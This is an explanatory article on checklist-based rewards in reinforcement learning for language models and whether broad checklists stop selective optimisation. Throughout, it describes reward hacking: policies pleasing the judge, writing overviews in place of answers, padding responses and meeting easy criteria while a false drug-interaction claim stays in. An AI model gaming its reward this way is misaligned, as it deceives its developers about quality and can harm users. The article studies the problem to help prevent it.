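# Do comprehensive reward checklists stop models from optimising only the easy criteria?

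## How a checklist becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to make a language model's answers more accurate and useful after the model has learned to write by predicting text. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, its answer to a prompt a response, and the number the reward.

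In checklist-based training, the reward comes from a list of criteria, usually written for one prompt. For a question about a patient's symptoms, one criterion might be that the response names the right diagnosis, and another that it mentions the usual treatment. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single number. Many papers call such a list a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the approach back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed set of written principles to every prompt. Lists written for individual prompts came later.

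### Tasks without an answer key

A short script can supply the reward for some tasks, such as a maths problem with one correct number or a computer program that can be tested. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. A script compared the model's final answer with the known one, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. The team did not use learned scoring models for the reasoning tasks, because it had seen the models being trained exploit them in large training runs. It also conceded that a dependable reward is hard to construct for a task such as writing.

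Many of the questions people ask a chat assistant have more than one acceptable answer. For example, if a patient asks about two medicines, a good answer has to be true, cover what the patient needs to know, and use words the patient understands. A script can't check all of this against an answer key.

Before checklists, developers had two main ways around the problem. They could train a reward model on many human comparisons between pairs of responses, so that it learned to predict which response people prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models tend to reward superficial features like length and formatting. Alternatively, developers could ask a judge for an overall mark from 1 to 10, but the judge then had to decide what the mark should depend on.

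A checklist defines "a good answer" in advance as a set of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can look up afterwards which of them a response failed. An answer key is a checklist with one criterion, "matches the known answer", which a script checks instead of a judge.

People can write the checklists, but language models usually write them at the scale of a training run. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI models a prompt and a reference answer and had them write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled by importance. An "essential" criterion carried a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes another method, in which a model looks at responses of varying quality and then lists the ways they could fail. Each criterion was meant to test only one thing and be as objective as possible, because mistakenly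 giving credit often does more harm in reinforcement learning than mistakenly withholding it.

### An example: ibuprofen and blood pressure

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablet?" *Cautions with other medicines*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), advises people who take medicine for high blood pressure to tell their doctor before they start ibuprofen. Ibuprofen may affect the way lisinopril, one such medicine, works, according to the NHS's *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements*. The review *OTC analgesics and drug interactions* cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which anti-inflammatory painkillers, the class that includes ibuprofen, raised mean blood pressure by 5.0 mm Hg. A response that simply says yes could therefore do harm.

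A small checklist for this prompt could look like the one below. Its criteria and weights are invented, and a real list would usually be longer.

| Kind of criterion | What the judge checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The response warns that ibuprofen can interfere with blood-pressure medicine | 10 |
| Completeness | It covers the dose, the length of treatment and when to see a doctor | 5 |
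| Style | It uses plain words | 3 |
| Formatting | It sets the advice out in short bullet points | 2 |

The factual criterion carries half the total weight, in line with Gunjal and colleagues' advice that factual correctness should outweigh matters such as stylistic clarity.

### One training step

In each training step, the policy first answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness so that the responses differ. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from a model with 7 billion parameters.

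The judge then receives the prompt, a response and the criteria, and scores each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as their judge. In their main formula, it grades each criterion separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which the judge grades all the criteria in one call.

The verdicts now have to become one number. The usual rule is a normalised weighted sum:

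$$r=\frac{w_1 s_1+w_2 s_2+\dots+w_K s_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one response, $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion met and 0 if not. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 20 criteria does not count for more than a prompt with 7. Under some other rules, a failed criterion can cancel the credit for the rest.

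A response to the ibuprofen question might say the combination is harmless, then fully explain dose, duration and warning signs in plain words and tidy bullet points. It would fail the factual criterion but meet the other three, so its reward would be (0 + 5 + 3 + 2) / 20 = 10/20 = 0.5.

A checklist can also name faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives faults negative weights in its version of the formula, and a response earns the absolute value of a fault's weight when the judge finds that fault absent. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect with criteria worded like "The response avoids misinformation".

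Last comes the update, which changes the policy's parameters. The most common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes in an account of training on maths problems. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, eight use it in its plain form, more than any other algorithm. GRPO compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. It takes the response's reward, subtracts the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

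$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of response $i$. The update makes that response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference model.

An example with a group of four answers shows what the comparison does. Answer A is the response from above, which gets the fact wrong but everything else right.

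| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completeness, style, formatting | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | Factual, completeness, style | 0.90 | +1.6 |
| C | Style, formatting | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| D | Completeness, formatting | 0.35 | −0.6 |

The average reward is 0.5, so answer A gains nothing. The update favours answer B, which has the fact right and lacks only the bullet points. But sampling is random, and the policy might not have produced B. Without it, the remaining three responses average about 0.37, and answer A is the best of them, with an advantage of +1.3. Training then makes A more likely, even though it contains the same false statement, because GRPO rewards a response for beating the others in its group, however good or bad they are.

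The basic form of GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so the policy receives no separate signal for each criterion. When answer A scores highest, training reinforces the sentence that calls the combination harmless as much as the bullet points that earned the credit.

Some developers use the same scores without a reinforcement-learning loop. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes sampling two responses per prompt and labelling the one with the higher checklist score "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

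### When the reward and the quality part ways

The checklist score is a proxy for the quality of the response, which nobody can compute directly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the actual quality stays the same or falls.

Definitions of reward hacking vary somewhat. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter one that requires the true objective to decrease. In *Rubric Dropout*, a policy hacks the reward when it learns to cater to the preferences of the judge that trains it, so that a stronger judge from another model family scores it much lower on unfamiliar prompts. None of these definitions requires intent. The update reinforces whatever scores well, which can include behaviour the designers never wanted. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, for instance, policies sometimes produced a high-level overview of a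 response instead of the response itself.

The problem is older than checklists. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for reward models trained on comparisons. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies.

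At first both scores rose. After a while the gold reward peaked and began to fall, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold reward well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The variable $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gain, and $\beta$ controls the loss that eventually overtakes it. Gold scores were higher when the proxy model was larger or was trained on more comparisons. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$.

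This was a synthetic experiment with models that are small by today's standards, but later work has confirmed the basic shape and added to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

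where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the divergence that the developer allows (in this formula $K$ has nothing to do with the number of criteria). Once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of $M$, further optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimising against the proxy. How hard one can safely push depends on how much the proxy contains about what people want.

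Neither experiment used a checklist, which differs from a learned reward model in ways that might help. Its criteria are explicit, and length alone earns nothing unless a criterion rewards it or the judge favours long responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, consider such rewards harder to game for this reason. They still saw the familiar pattern when they trained on first-draft checklists for health questions. The reward kept rising, but after about 60 steps the policy's win rate against a comparison model, their stand-in for true quality, dropped rapidly. Mahmoud and colleagues argue more generally that a checklist reward is still a proxy despite its added structure, because the policy learns to pass the checklist as the judge applies it.

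Checklists are particularly prone to a form of reward hacking called selective optimisation, in which a policy raises its score by meeting the easy criteria while the hard ones stay unmet. A list mixes criteria that a policy can learn to meet quickly, such as using bullet points, with others that demand knowledge it may lack, such as how two drugs interact. If the ibuprofen checklist contained only its style and formatting criteria, the false answer would earn the full reward. The obvious repair would be to add the missing criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues accordingly ask for lists that span factual accuracy, completeness and style, among other things. However, the checklist in the example already covers facts, completeness, style and formatting, and the false answer still earned half of the reward. This leaves open whether covering all four kinds of criteria prevents selective optimisation.

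## Why a quality left out of the reward gets neglected

The main argument for comprehensive rewards comes from economics. If an employee's pay depends on only part of the job, the employee has a reason to neglect the rest. Similarly, when a model is trained on a partial checklist, nothing in the reward pushes it towards the qualities the checklist omits.

### Employees with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests measure and stop developing students' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills. Similarly, a factory worker paid per piece can make more pieces by making them badly or neglecting the machines.

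In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees a noisy measure of some of them. Pay rises in proportion to what the employer measures. In the main version, the worker's burden depends only on total effort, so more work on one task makes work on every other task more burdensome. Higher pay for one task therefore draws effort away from the others, even if their pay stays the same.

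How strongly should the employer reward the measurable task? Suppose a teacher has two tasks, basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), and nobody can measure the second. The best rate of pay for the first is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the test scores. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. The important term is $C_{12}$, which describes how work on one task changes the marginal burden of the other. It is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, which lowers the best rate, and negative if it makes the other easier, which raises the best rate.

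The best rate can even be zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner who hires a building contractor can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would move all the contractor's effort to finishing on time. This assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and is willing to direct that effort where the homeowner wants it.

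A language model can already write passable answers before checklist training starts, so its answers, too, can get worse under a lopsided reward. The closest equivalent of a flat fee is to optimise less, with fewer training steps or a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, but this also gives up much of the improvement the developer wanted. A comprehensive checklist instead tries to measure more of the job.

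### A budget for four qualities

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model has an effort budget of 1 to divide among accuracy, completeness, style and formatting, and that the true value of its response is

$$V=\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}+\sqrt{x_3}+\sqrt{x_4},\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4=1$$

where $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the amounts of effort. The square roots mean that the first bit of effort on a quality brings the most. An even split gives 4 × √0.25 = 2.0, which is the highest possible value.

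Now suppose the reward contains only three of the four square roots. Effort on the fourth quality adds nothing to the reward, so optimisation moves that effort to the other three. Each gets a third of the budget, and the true value falls to 3 × √(1/3) = 1.73.

| Number of qualities rewarded | Effort on each rewarded quality | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
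| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Value in the example falls by only about 13% when one quality vanishes, partly because it adds the qualities together, so the others can compensate. If it multiplied them, the value would be zero, as in the contractor's case, where the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. The loss is also small because the example assumes that a neglected quality contributes nothing at worst. But a false statement about a drug interaction can do harm, so its contribution could be far below zero.

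Training on a partial reward can still be better than no training. A model that wastes half its budget and spreads the rest evenly across the four qualities would have a value of 1.41 before training. Rewarding only three of the qualities would raise this to 1.73, although the fourth would get none of the budget.

### When an omission does unlimited damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives general conditions under which an incomplete reward does harm. In its model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a reward that depends on only $J<L$ of them. The person's utility $U$ increases with every attribute. A state $s$ of the world is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, and $C$ also increases with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. The robot maximises its reward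 subject to the constraint.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises this reward, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens when they reward any other pair of attributes.

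The first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose the process has settled with an omitted attribute still above its minimum. The robot could then lower that attribute slightly, use the room this frees to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn more, so the process had not settled. An omitted attribute ending at its minimum need not be a disaster, as the budget example shows.

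The second theorem states that every incomplete reward can do unlimited damage if and only if, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this condition means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Unlimited damage means that for any $u$, any continuous reward that increases in the attributes it covers, and any omitted attribute, full optimisation ends with utility no higher than $u$ if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

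Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that are easier to check and that guarantee compactness:

- Utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- The amount of the constraint used up by a small increase in an attribute never falls below some fixed positive number.
- The utility gained per unit of constraint used, which they call the attribute's sensitivity, never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero.

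The last condition is a form of diminishing returns, which many qualities of a text plausibly have. A first warning in a medical answer helps a lot, for example, but an eleventh helps very little. The possible harm from leaving a quality out of the reward then depends mainly on how bad that quality can get.

They also consider a remedy besides completing the reward. If the robot could keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen reward would be a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes.

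Alternatively, the person could replace the reward at regular intervals. This does not help if the robot would destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, because the person's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a rewarded one. With such a robot, a reward that covers the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity improves utility as long as the steps are small. The person has to update the list as priorities change, and improvement is no longer guaranteed once the top $J+1$ attributes are equally sensitive.

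Combining both remedies works best. At each step, the person rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. If utility is concave and the constraint is convex, this process reaches the best possible state. In this model, a reward with two well-chosen attributes can beat a much longer fixed list if someone keeps revising it and the robot can hold the other attributes constant.

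### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect. A switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is a step back. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

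They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers below are in that order.

| True value of each room | Reward for each room | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together earn more than the kitchen, which is worth more |

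The reward in the top row is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen. Covering every room doesn't guarantee safety, since the reward in the bottom row does so and is not safe. Leaving things out does no harm here as long as everything omitted, taken together, matters no more than any single thing the reward includes.

The robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition to the theorem to exclude a degenerate case.

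The result changes when policies can vary continuously, so that the probability of each action can shift slightly in any direction. A proxy that is not constant is then unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The same is true even if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible reward, or only almost deterministic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the same result from a more general theory.

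A language model samples each token from probabilities that training adjusts in small steps, so it resembles the continuous case more than the cleaning robot. The match is not exact, since the theorem assumes a finite environment and no real network can represent every possible policy. By this standard, almost any checklist is hackable, however comprehensive, because an unhackable one would need weights that reproduce the true ranking perfectly.

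But a proxy fails this standard if it misranks even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to actual hacking. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that a comprehensive checklist is as risky as a narrow one.

### Why naming every quality is not enough

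These results show that omitting a quality from the reward is dangerous, but a checklist that covers every quality can still be unsafe if it gives one the wrong weight or measures it badly.

The budget example shows how much weights matter. Suppose the reward includes all four qualities but weights their square roots 10, 5, 3 and 2, although all four matter equally. Optimisation then splits the budget in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the first quality gets 72% and the fourth 3%. The true value is 1.70, slightly worse than the 1.73 from leaving one quality out and weighting the other three correctly.

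Poor measurement has a similar effect. Suppose the first three qualities have the right weights, but the fourth has a yes-or-no criterion that a response can meet with 1% of the budget. Further effort on the fourth earns no more reward, so the other three share the remaining 99%, and the true value is 1.82. Including the criterion recovers less than half of the value lost by omitting the quality.

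Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI training. They assume that a model's behaviour depends partly on the reward and partly on what its developers want, which it has already absorbed to some degree. If $v_i$ is the true importance of quality $i$ and $w_i$ its weight in the reward, the model acts as if the quality had the weight

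$$\lambda w_i+(1-\lambda)v_i\ \text{ if the reward covers it, and }\ (1-\lambda)v_i\ \text{ if not}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the reward. An omitted quality then gets too little effort but not necessarily none. With $\lambda=0.5$ and three of four equally important qualities rewarded, the fourth gets 8% of the budget instead of 25%, and the true value is 1.94. A quality that the reward covers can also get too little effort if its weight is too low compared with the others.

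Wang and Huang conclude that some distortion is inevitable under any finite evaluation, because they assume that quality always has more dimensions than the evaluation covers. They allow that an omitted quality can still benefit from effort on a related one. For instance, more careful reasoning might make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

Mahmoud and colleagues report that factual precision, relevance and conciseness can decline when the checklist leaves them out. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that conciseness declined even though some criteria asked for it, because heavily covered qualities dominated the total reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that a weighted sum gives a criterion the same share of the reward however hard it is to meet.

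### Do the qualities of a text compete?

The economic models all assume a scarce resource. Without one, a language model could improve the rewarded qualities without worsening the others, and an omitted quality might stay as it was. A factory worker's tasks compete for limited hours, but it is less obvious what accuracy and formatting would compete for in a text. Three candidates are length, attention and the training signal.

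Criteria compete for space only when something limits the length of a response. With a cap of 100 words, a full account of the dose could crowd out the warning about blood pressure. Without a cap, the policy can write more and include both. In Xia and colleagues' chat training, the average response grew by 38% between steps 400 and 600, and the policy gained credit by listing irrelevant or redundant content. Completeness and accuracy did not have to compete for space in such responses, but both could conflict with conciseness.

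There is some evidence that attention is limited too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 1 to 12 constraints at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with scripts. Each additional constraint reduced the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

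However, the failures were almost independent. Vasileva found a weak positive correlation between success on one constraint and success on another, 0.067 on average. If meeting one constraint used up attention that another needed, the correlation should have been negative. Adding constraints made each one somewhat harder to meet, but particular pairs didn't compete much directly. The size of the effect varied greatly, from a 2% loss per added constraint for Claude 4.7 Opus to 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These were finished models that could read the constraints in the prompt, so the experiment can't show how training divides a policy's attention among criteria.

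The training signal is the strongest candidate. A policy receives one number per response, and every quality has to share it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for what happens to each quality in a small training step:

$$\text{change in quality } m\approx\eta\cdot\text{Cov}(r_m,\,s)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $r_m$ measures the quality, $s$ is the combined score, and the covariance is over the policy's own responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. A quality improves if the responses that do well on it also tend to score well overall, and declines if they tend to score badly.

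The same reasoning applies to a quality with no weight in the reward. If the ibuprofen checklist had no factual criterion, 10 points would remain for completeness, style and formatting. Of the four sampled answers in the earlier example, A gets the fact wrong but meets all three remaining criteria, so its reward would rise from 0.50 to 1.00 and its advantage from 0 to +1.4. B is the only answer with the fact right, and its advantage would fall from +1.6 to +0.3. Training would still reinforce B slightly because it happens to be complete and in plain words. If B had been less complete, training would have made the only correct answer less likely. Whether training reinforces an omitted quality therefore depends on which rewarded qualities appear alongside it in the policy's own responses, and this can change during training.

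Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on maths problems. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, seven of the nine improved all three qualities, but the ordinary weighted sum did not. At the larger sizes of 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell in every model they tried except Qwen3-8B-Base. Accuracy was part of the reward in all these runs, so it did not fall because it was left out.

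## What training on broad checklists has improved

Checklist training has raised models' scores on medical questions, science questions, writing and instruction following, sometimes by a wide margin. Most of the researchers wanted comprehensive checklists, and some credit that breadth for part of the gain. The experiments provide good evidence for writing criteria separately for each prompt. The evidence for breadth is weaker, because the experiments nearly always changed something else along with it.

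### What designers mean by comprehensive

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a good checklist:

- It draws on expert knowledge of the facts and reasoning an answer needs, either directly from people or from a good reference answer.
- It covers several dimensions of quality, including factual accuracy, logical coherence, completeness, style and safety. It also has criteria for common or dangerous errors, which they call pitfalls.
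- It gives more weight to the criteria that matter more.
- A judge can grade each criterion on its own, without outside information.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* sets a stricter standard, under which a response is acceptable if and only if it meets every criterion. Each criterion therefore has to be necessary, and the checklist can't omit any requirement. The false ibuprofen answer is unacceptable by this definition, but the method trains on a weighted average, which would still give it partial credit.

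The two standards also differ on whether a comprehensive checklist should include optional criteria, which would improve an answer but aren't required. Gunjal and colleagues include them, and 22% of the criteria in their medical data are optional. The stricter definition excludes them. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) also exclude them in *Soft-SVeRL*, where they tell the model that writes their checklists to be exhaustive but to omit anything a completely correct response could do without.

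### Checklists drawn from the ways answers fail

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* calls its method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, or RLCF. The researchers compared two ways of writing the checklists. In the direct method, a large model reads the instruction and lists criteria, which may merely repeat the instruction. In the other method, the large model bases the criteria on how responses fail, using sample responses from four smaller models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The large model also gives each criterion a weight from 0 to 100.

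It is unclear whether the second, failure-based method made the lists more comprehensive. When the researchers rated lists for 50 fairly easy instructions by hand, comprehensiveness rose from 74.0 with the direct method to 82.0 with the failure-based one. When GPT-4o rated lists for all 500 instructions in the same benchmark, it fell from 69.2 to 64.8. The researchers describe the trends in the two evaluations as consistent, but the comprehensiveness results conflict. The difference could come from the raters or from the sets of instructions. The failure-based lists did better overall in both evaluations, and they also led to better models on two of the three benchmarks used to compare the methods.

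The researchers then made failure-based checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each response from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a script could check a criterion exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They used the totals to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, keeping only the 40% of response pairs whose scores differed most on at least one criterion.

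For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model. They also trained it with DPO on the preferences of two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In another run, the same judge gave each response one overall score without a checklist. They tested the resulting models on five benchmarks. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare its answers with another model's on ordinary requests.

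| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitation of the larger model | 66.9 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
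| Checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks, though Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The IFEval gain also depends on the scoring. The table uses lenient scoring, which tidies a response slightly before checking it. Under strict scoring, the model's score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

The run with one overall score is the most informative comparison, because it used the same judge as the checklist run and a nearly identical prompt. Training on that score made the model worse on every benchmark, though only marginally on Arena-Hard. The researchers also had the judge rate four fixed qualities for every prompt: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Training on these ratings gave 80.0 on InFoBench, better than training on the overall score but well below the 84.1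 from criteria written for each prompt.

FollowBench, which sorts its constraints by type, provides the most direct evidence on selective optimisation. Content constraints narrow what an answer must address. For example, a question about interest rates might also require the answer to consider inflation. The figures below show how often a response met all its constraints.

| Training signal | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
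|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Checklists, judge and scripts | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| Checklists, scripts only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Checklists, judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |

Training with Skywork improved format and style, but content got worse, which is consistent with selective optimisation. With the full checklist method, content improved most, from 60.0 to 66.4. The researchers suggest that checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole instruction, while other rewards may encourage it to attend to only parts of it.

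However, the checklists did not have this effect when the judge alone scored them. Format then improved more than in any other run, and content fell below its starting level. Content was also worse when the researchers averaged fewer than 25 scores from the judge. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each category is only part of one benchmark. But they suggest that the gain on content depended on how accurately the criteria were scored as well as on which criteria the list contained.

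The generated lists also fell short of the paper's own definition. The overviews that early policies wrote instead of real responses evidently scored well without being acceptable. Presumably an overview can touch on every criterion without doing the task. The researchers therefore added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It has two parts:

- The response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.
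- Its tone suits the context and the instruction.

Earlier work addressed a similar problem by adding three hand-picked instructions to a reward model. Every checklist in the main experiments includes the universal requirement, so the results don't show how much of the improvement depends on it.

Checklist scores were also weaker than Skywork on safety. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, they identified the better response in 71.4% of the safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The researchers say that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training. A checklist based on the user's request may well omit reasons to refuse it.

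### Criteria for medical and scientific questions

Gunjal and colleagues built checklists for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Their requirements mention safety. The lists averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum of 7 they asked for.

One of their examples is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its seven criteria cover the formula, the recommended dose, the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, the steps of the calculation, the meaning of the base deficit, the patient's data and the risk of overcorrection. None concerns tone, plain wording or formatting, although the instructions for writing the lists mention style and empathy. A list written to be comprehensive can therefore be almost entirely about content.

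They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these lists in several ways. The best results came from having the judge read all the criteria and give a single mark from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. This produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on a mark given without a checklist. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice science questions. The gains were much smaller over a judge that compared each response with a reference answer.

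Gunjal and colleagues used the same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the reward and to grade the final HealthBench answers, which weakens that result. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well in the evaluation. The comparison runs were trained against GPT-4o-mini too, so they had a similar opportunity to exploit its mistakes. But only the checklist runs trained the model to meet written criteria, which HealthBench also uses to grade answers, and later work has found that small judges often mark criteria as met when they are not. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

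Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for all prompts. It had four equally weighted criteria:

- The response contains no factual errors.
- It fully answers all essential parts of the question.
- It is concise.
- It meets the user's practical needs.

This list arguably covers more kinds of quality than the seven criteria about bicarbonate, but it worked less well than the lists written for each prompt. The researchers think this is because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and how answers to it usually go wrong. *APTER* (2026) reports a similar result. With the training budget and algorithm settings fixed, lists written for each prompt gave a HealthBench score of 50.54, compared with 47.84 for five generic criteria.

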